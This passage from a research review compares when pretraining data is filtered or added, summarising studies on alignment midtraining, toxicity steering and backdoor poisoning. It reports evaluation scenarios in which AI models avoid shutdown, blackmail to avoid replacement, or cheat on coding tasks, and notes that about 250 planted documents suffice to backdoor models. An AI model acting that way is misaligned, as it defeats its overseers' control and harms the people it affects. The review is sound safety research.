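Late suppression also helped the smallest model when no filter was used, so it may be an option for a developer whose main phase is already over. But Glarou and Jaggi warn that a larger model might have enough capacity to keep its medical knowledge despite the reverse steps, particularly if ordinary training continues to include medical data. A final-phase filter would at least remove that data. They did not test a late filter and late suppression on the same model, so how well the two would work together is a guess.

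### What this implies for final-phase filtering

In the made-up example from the start of this report, an unfiltered model scores 50% on a test, a model with a filtered final phase scores 45%, and a model with whole-run filtering scores 30%. Someone trying to restore the full capability has to regain 5 points in the late-filtered model and 20 in the model filtered throughout. Even if both models regained points at the same rate, the late filter would offer far less protection.

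The late-filtered model would probably regain its points faster as well. Weight decay and interference weaken what a model learned in the main phase but don't necessarily erase it, and a few examples may be enough to bring it back. The long-input ability of Singhal and colleagues' larger model came back after a little more training, though facts may behave differently. Rathi and Radford's experiment with delayed filtering doesn't settle this either, because it measured how well the models predicted medical text before any retraining, not how fast they relearned it.

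O'Brien and colleagues place most hope in the difficulty of obtaining good text, but late filtering could also remove that obstacle. If a model was filtered for the whole run, the missing facts have to come from new text that contains them. If it trained on the relevant papers in its main phase, text on neighbouring subjects might be enough to bring the facts back. In that case, the scarcity of hazardous documents would protect the late-filtered model much less.

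The closest experimental evidence points partly the other way. Rosati and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on a fixed amount of text for a harmless task and varied when that text appeared in a longer training run. In two such tasks, the model tended to take longer to relearn the task when the text had appeared earlier. Later training on other data can therefore slow relearning, and a long filtered final phase might protect better than a short one. But all the models in that comparison had seen the target text, so it can't show how close any of them came to a model that never had.

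A direct test would compare three otherwise identical models: one unfiltered, one filtered only in the final phase of pretraining, and one filtered throughout. Researchers would train all three first on unrelated text, then on documents covering half of a set of facts, and test them on the other half. If the model filtered only in the final phase recovered facts that the new documents didn't contain, while the model filtered throughout stayed at chance, then late filtering would have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

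## Does late curation change dispositions as much as curation throughout?

It depends on whether the developer adds text or filters it out. Tice and colleagues added a small amount of text about well-behaved AI near the end of base-model training. This changed the base model's choices at least as much as spreading eleven times that amount over the whole run, though post-training then undid part of the change. They did not test filtering out text about badly behaved AI only at the end. An older experiment with much smaller models tested late filtering of offensive text and personal data, and no late method matched the best method applied from the start.

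### Stories about AI, early and late

Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios. Each scenario has an aligned action, which respects the developers' intentions, and a misaligned action, which gives the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown.

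Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, other language models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar choice, takes either the good or the bad action, and explains why it avoided the alternative. The documents were written as news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to new scenarios.

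The researchers added these documents, called stories here for short, at three different times:

- **Throughout:** about 1% of the text in both stages, or 5.5 billion tokens in all.
- **Mid-training only:** 500 million tokens, the same ones that the "throughout" model received in this stage.
- **Last billion tokens:** 500 million tokens of stories and 500 million of replayed text, in a short extra stage after mid-training.

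All of these models also trained on the unfiltered text. The filtered model received no stories, and a blocklist removed most text about AI from both of its training stages. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered for the whole run | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Aligned stories throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
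| Aligned stories in mid-training only | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Aligned stories in the last billion tokens | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Misaligned stories throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Misaligned stories in mid-training only | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Misaligned stories in the last billion tokens | 73.5% | 67.9% |

Stories moved the base model further the later they came in training. This is odd, because the "throughout" model was trained on everything the mid-training model was, plus another 5 billion tokens of stories. With misaligned stories, the extra exposure seems to have made the model behave better. Its rate of misaligned choices fell substantially during the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, even though the share of misaligned stories stayed the same. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would explain this.

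The moving average of updates doesn't explain it either. The stories' total coefficient is about seven times as large in the "throughout" model as in the mid-training one, calculated with these models' learning rates and the weight decay of O'Brien and colleagues' models, whose settings they mostly share. It is nearly the same in the two late models, which trained on the same number of story tokens at the same average learning rate, yet those models chose the misaligned action 6.0% and 0.9% of the time.

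Something other than the coefficient must matter. Less unrelated text followed the stories in the last-billion-token model, so there was less to disturb what the model had learned from them. The stories also made up half of the text instead of about 1%. The experiment changed timing and concentration together, so it can't separate their effects.

### The order changes after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. It consisted of about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning on conversations, followed by preference training on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the article questions, with and without a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question:

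| Model after post-training | No system prompt | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered for the whole run | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned stories throughout | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned stories in mid-training only | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned stories in the last billion tokens | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned stories throughout | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned stories in mid-training only | 44.6% | 42.3% |
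| Misaligned stories in the last billion tokens | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Without a system prompt, the model with aligned stories throughout now does best. Post-training made all three aligned-story models worse, but this one lost only 4 points, while the mid-training model lost 18 and the last-billion-token model lost 14. The researchers think the safety examples in post-training matched their scenarios poorly, since the examples dealt mostly with harmful requests and toxic language rather than deception or power-seeking.

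The formula from the start of this report, (A − F) / (A − W), also works for late addition. Here A is the unfiltered model's rate, F the rate with late stories and W the rate with stories throughout. The results are the share of the full effect that late addition achieved:

| Condition | Mid-training only | Last billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 109% | 123% |
| Post-trained, no system prompt | 49% | 91% |
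| Post-trained, told it is an AI assistant | 73% | 93% |
| Post-trained, told to be helpful, honest and harmless | 81% | 100% |

In the base models, late addition appears better than addition throughout the run. After post-training, however, the same mid-training intervention achieves between half and four fifths of the full effect, depending on a one-line prompt. Intervening only in the last billion tokens worked almost as well as intervening throughout the run under every prompt, with only 500 million tokens of stories.

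The "throughout" model trained on eleven times as many story tokens as the late models, so its advantage after post-training could come from the early start or from the larger amount. A fairer test would spread the same 500 million tokens over the whole run. Adding the stories late also reduced general ability slightly less. After post-training, the average score on seven benchmarks was 49% for the unfiltered model, 47% for both late models and 45% for the model with aligned stories throughout.

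After post-training, the researchers also trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, which barely changed the misalignment rates. But fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice made the unfiltered model, the filtered model and the two models with stories throughout pretraining broadly misaligned. None of the four kinds of pretraining gave consistent protection. A disposition can therefore persist through a lot of harmless training and still change after a small amount of narrow, harmful training.

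### How much weight the numbers can bear

Each model in this study comes from a single training run, and the error bars show variation between eight versions of the prompt, not between runs. That matters little for a drop from 45% to 9%, but it makes the difference between the two late models, 24% and 15%, much less certain, especially since nobody has a good explanation for why mid-training should be the worst of the three times.

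Some of the gap between the unfiltered model's 45% and the filtered model's 31% may come from a preference for one answer position rather than from a worse disposition. With two options, a model that picks at random chooses the misaligned action half the time. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would also score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest position preference, both before and after post-training. Rates of 1% or 74% are too far from 50% for position preference to explain them.

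The stories also closely resemble the test. The researchers tried two other kinds of text in mid-training, both fiction, including about 880 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI. The targeted stories worked much better than either, even though the novels supplied more text. Fiction is mostly plot and scenery, so it may contain too little about how an AI should decide. The textbook questions had no matching stories, but the same model wrote them in the same two-option format, and they cover similar risks. A good score on them is therefore weaker evidence of a general change in character than it seems.

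The test also measures which answer a model gives, not what it would do with real tools and a long task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The misaligned answer is evidently easy to recognise, so the test mostly measures which character the model takes on. Other training can have a similar effect. The finished Olmo 3 7B model, which had none of these stories, scored 15.2% without a system prompt, the same as the model with aligned stories in its last billion tokens.

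### The missing filtered model

Tice and colleagues never trained a model with an unfiltered main phase and filtered mid-training, so their results show the effect of adding data late but not of omitting it late. Training this model would have taken one more mid-training run, because they already had the unfiltered checkpoint from which the mid-training-only models started and the filtered mid-training mixture used for the filtered model.

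The late-addition results are not a substitute for a test of late filtering. The blocklist removed about 46.5 billion tokens from the main phase and 3.4 billion from mid-training, which lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Adding just 0.5 billion tokens of aligned stories in mid-training lowered it by 39 and 35 points, respectively. The stories describe what an AI does in dilemmas like those in the test, whereas the blocklist caught anything from software articles to an interview that mentioned conflict with another intelligent species.

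Filtering only the mid-training data would have withheld about 7% of the flagged text without adding any examples of how the model should behave. The stories added late in training worked because they gave the model something new to imitate.

Filtering added little once the model had aligned stories. The researchers repeated all three story designs on filtered text:

| Aligned stories | Base, unfiltered text | Base, filtered text | Post-trained, unfiltered text | Post-trained, filtered text |
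|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 4.2% | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| Mid-training only | 6.0% | 2.3% | 24.2% | 20.4% |
| Last billion tokens | 0.9% | 2.8% | 15.2% | 11.9% |

The post-trained columns are for models without a system prompt. Filtering the whole run changed the rate by at most 5 points, and twice made it slightly worse. At least on this test, a developer who can add good examples late would therefore gain little from filtering AI text. Filtering only the final phase would presumably do even less.

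### When to introduce safety text

Sam and colleagues varied when they started adding a different kind of data. Their safety text included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version, they also scattered a special marker through harmful passages so that the model learned to associate the marker with harm.

The marker allows a safer way of generating text, called SafeBeam, which develops ten continuations in parallel and discards the five in which the model gives the marker the highest probability of coming next. Ordinary sampling just picks each next token at random from the most likely candidates.

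The safety text started at the beginning of the run, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Before the start, each model trained only on text rated safe. The best time depended on how the researchers generated answers and what further training the model had received:

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model completing harmful prompts | 20% or 60% | Beginning |
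| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | Beginning |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | Beginning |
| Against automatically optimised attack prompts | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it depends on a reliable link between the marker and harmful text, which the model then has longer to learn. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and found that harmful and safe text were easier to tell apart when the safety text had started earlier. For ordinary sampling, they hypothesise that a model may learn safe behaviour more robustly once it has a good grasp of language and the world. Neither explanation fully accounts for the attack-prompt results.

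A later start also means less safety text. The model that began receiving it 60% of the way through training had it for 240 billion tokens, while the one that received it from the beginning had it for all 600 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't rise or fall steadily with the amount, so the amount alone can't explain the results. But with so few starting points, a middle one could have done best because timing and quantity had opposing effects.

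Even when carefully explained harmful content was introduced latest, 40% of the run remained, whereas a final phase is usually much shorter. Every model also began with safe-only text, so later training never had to counteract the raw harmful material that an ordinary main phase contains. The experiment tests when to introduce the explained content, and it can't show whether a clean final phase undoes the effects of a mixed main phase.

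Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four, which raises a problem for the idea that whole-run filtering is the standard to aim for. None of the four was trained on unfiltered text, so the result doesn't show that filtering is worse than doing nothing. But it suggests that a model trained without harmful text can be less safe than one trained on harmful text with an explanation of why it is harmful.

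### Why exposure to bad text can help

One possible reason is that a model needs a clear internal concept of bad behaviour before later training can suppress it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They started from the theory that a network has more concepts to represent than independent directions in its internal activity, so some concepts must share directions. If a concept is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then disturb other abilities too.

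In a tiny artificial network, the overlap for a rare pattern fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it. They then trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. They trained two models for each mixture, with 4chan's share ranging from zero to 25%. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from a model's internal activity more accurately when its training data included 4chan.

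The table gives toxicity scores on prompts from the Toxigen dataset, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Later correction | Clean text only | 10% of text from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but every correction left it less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The advantage was large for steering and preference training and very small for supervised fine-tuning. When forum text exceeded about 10% of the training data, the benefit of steering shrank again.

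Along with these gains, strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss on ordinary text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. Weak steering was a better tradeoff, since the two models had almost the same loss. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with toxic text trained on slightly more text overall. But 10% more training hardly seems enough to explain such large differences.

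This suggests a reason to filter only the final phase, besides saving computation. An unfiltered main phase would teach the model what toxicity is, and a clean final phase might make it less inclined to produce toxic text. But the researchers mixed the toxic text in throughout training and never varied its timing, so the effect of a clean final phase is a guess.

Tice and colleagues' experiment with misaligned stories provides some support for this. After post-training, the model that had the stories throughout chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. The two models that had them late stayed at about 45%. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for later training to target. If that's right, the timing of bad text matters a great deal, and the end of training is the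 worst place for it. Here too, though, the model that had the stories throughout saw eleven times as much misaligned text as the models that had them late.

These results broadly fit O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis that filtering works better for harms that depend on precise facts than for general tendencies. Their whole-run biology filter reduced knowledge almost to chance on the cloze test, whereas the model in Tice and colleagues' experiment still chose the misaligned action in almost a third of cases after AI text was filtered. That filter did lower the rate somewhat, so filtering can help with dispositions, but it seems to help less than showing the model what to do instead.

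### Late filtering of offensive text and private data

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the missing design in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, but only with models of 124 million parameters trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted models that avoided offensive text, didn't give out personal information and followed a style guide for Python code. They scored the training text automatically for each goal and compared several ways of using the scores.

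One method, filtering, discarded the worst documents and repeated the others. Another, called conditional training, kept everything but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line. When the model generates text, it starts from the "good" marker. The other three methods changed the training objective, for example by penalising the model for predicting bad text.

The researchers applied each of the five methods to the whole run and, separately, to only the last 50% or 10% of the tokens. The late versions, including late filtering, started from a model that had trained normally up to that point and used the same text in the same order.

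None of the late methods matched conditional training from the start on any of the three tasks, though the gap was clear only for offensive text and personal information. For personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013, where lower is better. The best late method scored 0.0018 when it covered half the run and 0.0023 when it covered about a tenth. Models trained conditionally from the start also took ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts to reveal as much personal information as the late-trained models did after one round.

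The researchers also compared each method with its late version. Starting early tended to help more for methods that worked well overall, and whole-run filtering ranked first or second at reducing unwanted content on every task. So late filtering probably fell well short of whole-run filtering, at least for offensive text and personal information.

This is the most direct evidence here on late omission, but it comes from very small models and an older training method. The late versions restarted the learning-rate schedule, and their data wasn't a curated mixture like those used in current final phases. Late conditional training was also at a disadvantage because the model had to learn two new markers and got worse for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter late phase. Late filtering needed no new markers but still did no better than the best late result.

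Even in this experiment, the most reliable method was conditional training, which left the bad text in and labeled it. Whole-run filtering also reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. A developer who wants to change a disposition might do better to label the unwanted text from the start than to remove it at any stage.

### How planted behaviour fades

Researchers can also study omission by planting a behaviour in a model, then measuring how much of it remains after further training on ordinary data with no examples of the behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In their test, the trigger made an English-language model switch to German.

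After the behaviour had become almost perfectly reliable, further training on clean text weakened it slowly, at a rate that depended on how the planted examples were mixed into the earlier data. The study compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them. But one would expect slow fading when later training simply leaves out the planted examples.

Other results in the same paper suggest that clean text dilutes such behaviour very little. When planted documents were scattered through the whole run, 250 were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked about equally well in the largest models as in the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. A final-phase filter can't remove planted documents that the model has already seen, and extra clean data seems to weaken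 their effect only slowly.

Broad dispositions might fade faster than backdoors during a final phase of curated data. A general tendency such as rudeness affects the model's predictions for all kinds of text, so training on polite, careful writing would counteract it directly. Clean text never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it provides little training signal to change the model's response to that trigger. A tendency that appears only in rare situations, such as when an AI could avoid being shut down, may behave more like a backdoor, because a mixture of mathematics, code and encyclopaedia articles rarely covers such situations.

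## Do dispositions instilled late survive post-training?

Some dispositions survive, but a developer can't count on it. Those taught in the final phase of pretraining have lasted best when post-training reinforced them or when the test closely resembled the training text. In other experiments, they almost disappeared on realistic tests after reasoning training, and fine-tuning on a few contrary examples reversed them.

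The final phase of pretraining is influential partly because it comes last, which is no longer true once post-training begins. A tendency that a model learned early and still has at the end of pretraining has already persisted through hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, while one learned in the last billion tokens has been followed by far less training that could have erased it.

Post-training also works directly on dispositions, so it can overwrite or build on those instilled in the final phase of pretraining. In Tice and colleagues' 6.9B models, much of the effect of adding stories about well-behaved AI late in pretraining survived fine-tuning and preference training. Other teams have since tried similar methods with larger models, other kinds of text and reinforcement learning.

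### The same stories before reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of Tice and colleagues' stories on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI takes the aligned action, and another on the same number of documents in which the AI takes the misaligned action. The third skipped this stage.

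All three versions then went through the same reasoning post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the stories. The three models ended up with similar general ability.

The effect of the stories depended on how far the test was from the training text:

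- **Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues.** The model with aligned stories did best and the one with misaligned stories did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller again on the textbook questions, which had no matching stories. All three models chose the aligned action far more often than Tice and colleagues' models had.
- **Seven chat tests.** These included deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five of the tests, the two kinds of story led to similar scores. Aligned stories gave the better result on blackmail, but misaligned stories did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.
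- **Agentic tests.** In these the model could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks. Averaged over the tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

On the chat tests, both models with stories did at least as well as the one without. OpenAI's researchers suggest that stories of either kind make alignment more salient to the model, so it may learn good behaviour more efficiently during reinforcement learning. This resembles the finding that some 4chan text in pretraining made toxicity easier to correct later. But the model without stories was also trained on 340 million fewer tokens, so unrelated text might have helped too.

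The researchers also think that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that other material, such as documents about a model's specification, might work better than fictional dilemmas. They chose mid-training because developers are more likely to adopt a change they can try cheaply, but they add that inserting the data earlier might produce dispositions that last through reinforcement learning.

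### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied concern for animals, a value that ordinary post-training mostly ignores. They had a language model write documents, such as institutional reports, that associated AI assistants with this concern. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on roughly 2,500 of these documents, and another on about as many questions with compassionate answers. Both copies then received general instruction tuning unrelated to animals.

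The test, called ANIMA, has 26 questions about situations such as farming and wildlife management. Another language model judges whether each answer meets criteria such as acknowledging that an animal can feel pain.

| General instruction examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

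After 5,000 examples, the document-trained model no longer scored significantly higher on compassion than the answer-trained model, but this does not show that the value disappeared. The document-trained model lost about 25 points, while the answer-trained model gained 11, possibly because it got used to the format of the general examples. The original lead may also be partly due to the amount of training data, since the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens and the answers only 0.19 million.

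A fairer control was a model trained on documents about urban density, generated in the same way. The model trained on animal documents showed more compassion towards humans than this control did, and the difference persisted after instruction tuning.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from Tice and colleagues' because of the order of training. They trained on the documents after instruction tuning, whereas Tice and colleagues started from a base model. But order can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a base model on the documents, and ordinary instruction tuning still greatly reduced its compassion scores, though reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not.

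The topic of the later training may matter more. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started from a model mid-trained on 3,000 animal documents. That model scored 60.2% on the English questions of a larger version of ANIMA.

| Subject of the later training | 5,000 examples of supervised fine-tuning | 1,500 examples of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | 35.7% | 15.4% |
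| Coding | 65.2% | 30.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning on code left the value intact, while the same amount of training on general helpfulness removed much of it. One explanation is that answering everyday requests relies more than writing code does on the parts of the network used for moral judgement. Reinforcement learning on either subject lowered the score.

However, some of the drop may be general damage to the model. After helpfulness fine-tuning, its score fell from 56% to 22% on the control questions, which test whether it avoids extending moral concern to things that can't plausibly feel anything. A model that had only become less compassionate shouldn't do worse on these. The two reinforcement learning runs also used different reward models, so the difference in their results may not come from the subject alone.

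### Training on a specification or constitution

Some developers write a document, called a model specification or a constitution, that describes how they want a model to behave and why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss such a specification, then fine-tuned them on conversations that show the desired behaviour. They expected the documents to teach the reasons for the behaviour, so that the model would extend it correctly to new situations.

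In their toy example, two specifications explained the same preference for certain cheeses, one by the value of affordable goods and the other by pro-American values. The researchers trained one base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about cheese. The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Here, post-training didn't erase the effect of the late text, which determined what the models learned from the conversations.

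The researchers then tried a more serious test, in which the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. These are the average rates of harmful action:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on good behaviour with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

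The fine-tuning conversations were short exchanges without tools, so the improvement carried over to a very different setting. The documents totaled only 41 million tokens. Combining them with fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone at every amount from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, except that Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions either way when it had enough examples with written reasoning. Li, Wichers and colleagues warn that the benefit may therefore not survive very extensive reasoning training, though a test on which both models score almost perfectly can't show whether it does.

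In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic combined documents about the company's constitution with fictional stories about admirable AIs. In their best result, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. To test whether such gains last, they gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a Claude Haiku-sized model, three of which had been trained on constitutional documents. Those three started ahead of the fourth and stayed ahead throughout reinforcement learning.

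The reinforcement learning in Kutasov and colleagues' study used harmlessness tasks, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. They don't claim that their methods would keep a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. Their result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's, where nothing in post-training rewarded aligned behaviour as such.

A team at Google DeepMind tried a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on documents about desirable traits improved scores on most of the team's safety tests, and often added to the gain from fine-tuning on conversations. In early attempts, the models could name the traits when asked but didn't reliably show them. The team spent many weeks without a positive result and frequently damaged the model's general ability. The version that worked differed from the earlier attempts in several ways, and the team didn't test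 each change separately.

### When fine-tuning contradicts the late text

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, investigated when such effects break down. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents describing one of these motives, then gave it general instruction tuning.

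The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. So the effect of the late text lasted through ordinary instruction tuning and determined how the model generalized from the ambiguous examples.

Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut this figure from 90% to 13%. The reverse effect was weaker. A model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after ambiguous examples, and 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter instead. In conversation, the model that had mostly stopped following the charter could still recall its rules and said it valued them about as much as before. Asking a model about its values may therefore fail to reveal that post-training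 has changed its behaviour.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect, even without contrary examples. When a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised its share of charter choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 after reinforcement learning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

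Even when every fine-tuning example followed the charter, the model only partly picked up rules that those examples didn't demonstrate. Charter documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Baines and colleagues mostly trained each version once, in artificial worlds, and expect that leading developers have better methods. But real post-training data probably contains some contradictory examples, so sensitivity to a 2% share of them is a practical concern. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) likewise found that models trained to follow a constitution still learned to break its rules when reinforcement learning rewarded them for it, though they kept some of their trained character.

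### Equal amounts of text, early or late

None of these experiments tests OpenAI's suggestion that text used earlier in training has longer-lasting effects. Tice and colleagues varied the timing, but their early and late models were also trained on different amounts of text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference.

One experiment used 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens. For about a tenth of the documents, a language model wrote a short first-person comment judging the text by the values of a constitution. One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, another only in the final phase, and a third both times. All the models then received identical fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations written to express the same character as the comments.

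After fine-tuning, the model with early comments followed the constitution better than the one with late comments, by about 14 points on the harder questions. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, it made the risky choice about 19 points less often. Its lead over an ordinary model was about the same, 18 points, so the late comments had practically no effect on choices in the dilemmas. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the gap between early and late comments on the dilemmas was only about 4 points, which would be easy to miss in a small experiment.

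The late comments, however, worked at least as well as the early ones for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure strengthens the refusals learned in fine-tuning. Late text may therefore be enough for a narrow behaviour that post-training trains directly, but too weak for values that the model has to apply to unfamiliar problems.

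The early values also depended on post-training. Their advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations matched the character in the comments. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of every model, but the models trained with early comments kept their lead, and mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples largely prevented the weakening. The main comparisons use fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether the late comments changed the base model and the effect then faded, or whether they never changed it much.

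### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Model | Late text | Later training | Distance of test from late text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | 500M tokens of stories | Supervised and preference training, with some safety data | Near | Much of the effect remained |
| OpenAI | Similar to o4-mini | 340M tokens of stories | Supervised and reinforcement learning, no safety data | Near and far | Small effect near, almost none far |
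| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8B | 5M tokens on animals | General instruction tuning | Same value, new situations | Lead over question-and-answer training vanished |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | 32B | 41M tokens on a specification | Supervised training on the wanted behaviour | Far | Large effect |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Haiku-class | Constitution and stories | Supervised training, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Far | Lead remained |
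| Baines and colleagues | About 110B | 190M tokens on a charter | Supervised training on the task | Near | Large effect, reversed by 2% contrary examples |
| Minder and colleagues | 3B | 2.7B tokens of comments | Supervised training in the same character | Near and far | Weak on values, strong on jailbreaks |

The OpenAI and Tice et al. results conflict less than they appear to. Both teams found a lasting difference on the same multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's near-zero differences came from tests that resembled the stories much less. OpenAI's models also chose the aligned answer so often that the stories had less room to improve them.

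Distance can't explain everything, because documents about principles improved behaviour in agentic tests at Anthropic and in the 32B Qwen models. The most important difference is probably that post-training in both cases then rewarded or demonstrated good behaviour, whereas OpenAI deliberately did neither. The kind of text may matter too, since a document that explains a principle gives the model more to generalise from than a story about one dilemma.

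The amount of late text explains little by itself. A dose of 41 million tokens worked on a distant test where 340 million did not, although the two doses contained different material. Larger models also don't seem consistently harder to influence. Baines and colleagues found no effect in a 4-billion-parameter model, at doses of up to 50 million tokens, and large effects in much bigger ones. The amount of reinforcement learning could matter more than the amount of late text or model size, but no team has varied it over the range that commercial developers use.

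None of these studies compares filtering the final phase with filtering the whole run. Minder and colleagues came closest, training a model that never learned to predict the documents rated harmful. After fine-tuning, its value rankings were similar to the unfiltered model's, but they didn't train a version with only the final phase filtered. Some of these dispositions last, but the successful interventions all added text, so their results give little reason to expect the effect of a late filter to last.

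## Can a short annealing run predict what filtering a whole run would do?

A short annealing run can only partly predict what filtering a whole run would do. It can usually show whether adding a dataset helps a model, with roughly a tenth of the compute of a modest run from scratch. But it starts from a checkpoint already trained on the text a filter would remove, so it can't show what the model would be like without ever having trained on that text, which is what filtering researchers need to know. Measuring that would require a filtered checkpoint as well as an ordinary one, and about as much compute as training one 6.9-billion-parameter model.

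### Grading data at the end of a run

Small experiments are little help in predicting results on hard benchmarks, because a small or barely trained model scores near chance whatever its data. According to Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, a dataset's effect on difficult tests only becomes visible after a great deal of training, so measuring the effect of each dataset takes a lot of compute. They instead upsampled small specialised datasets at the end of training, and left individual datasets out of this phase to see which scores fell. Leaving a dataset out in this way is effectively final-phase filtering, though they did it to measure the dataset's usefulness, not to keep anything from the model.

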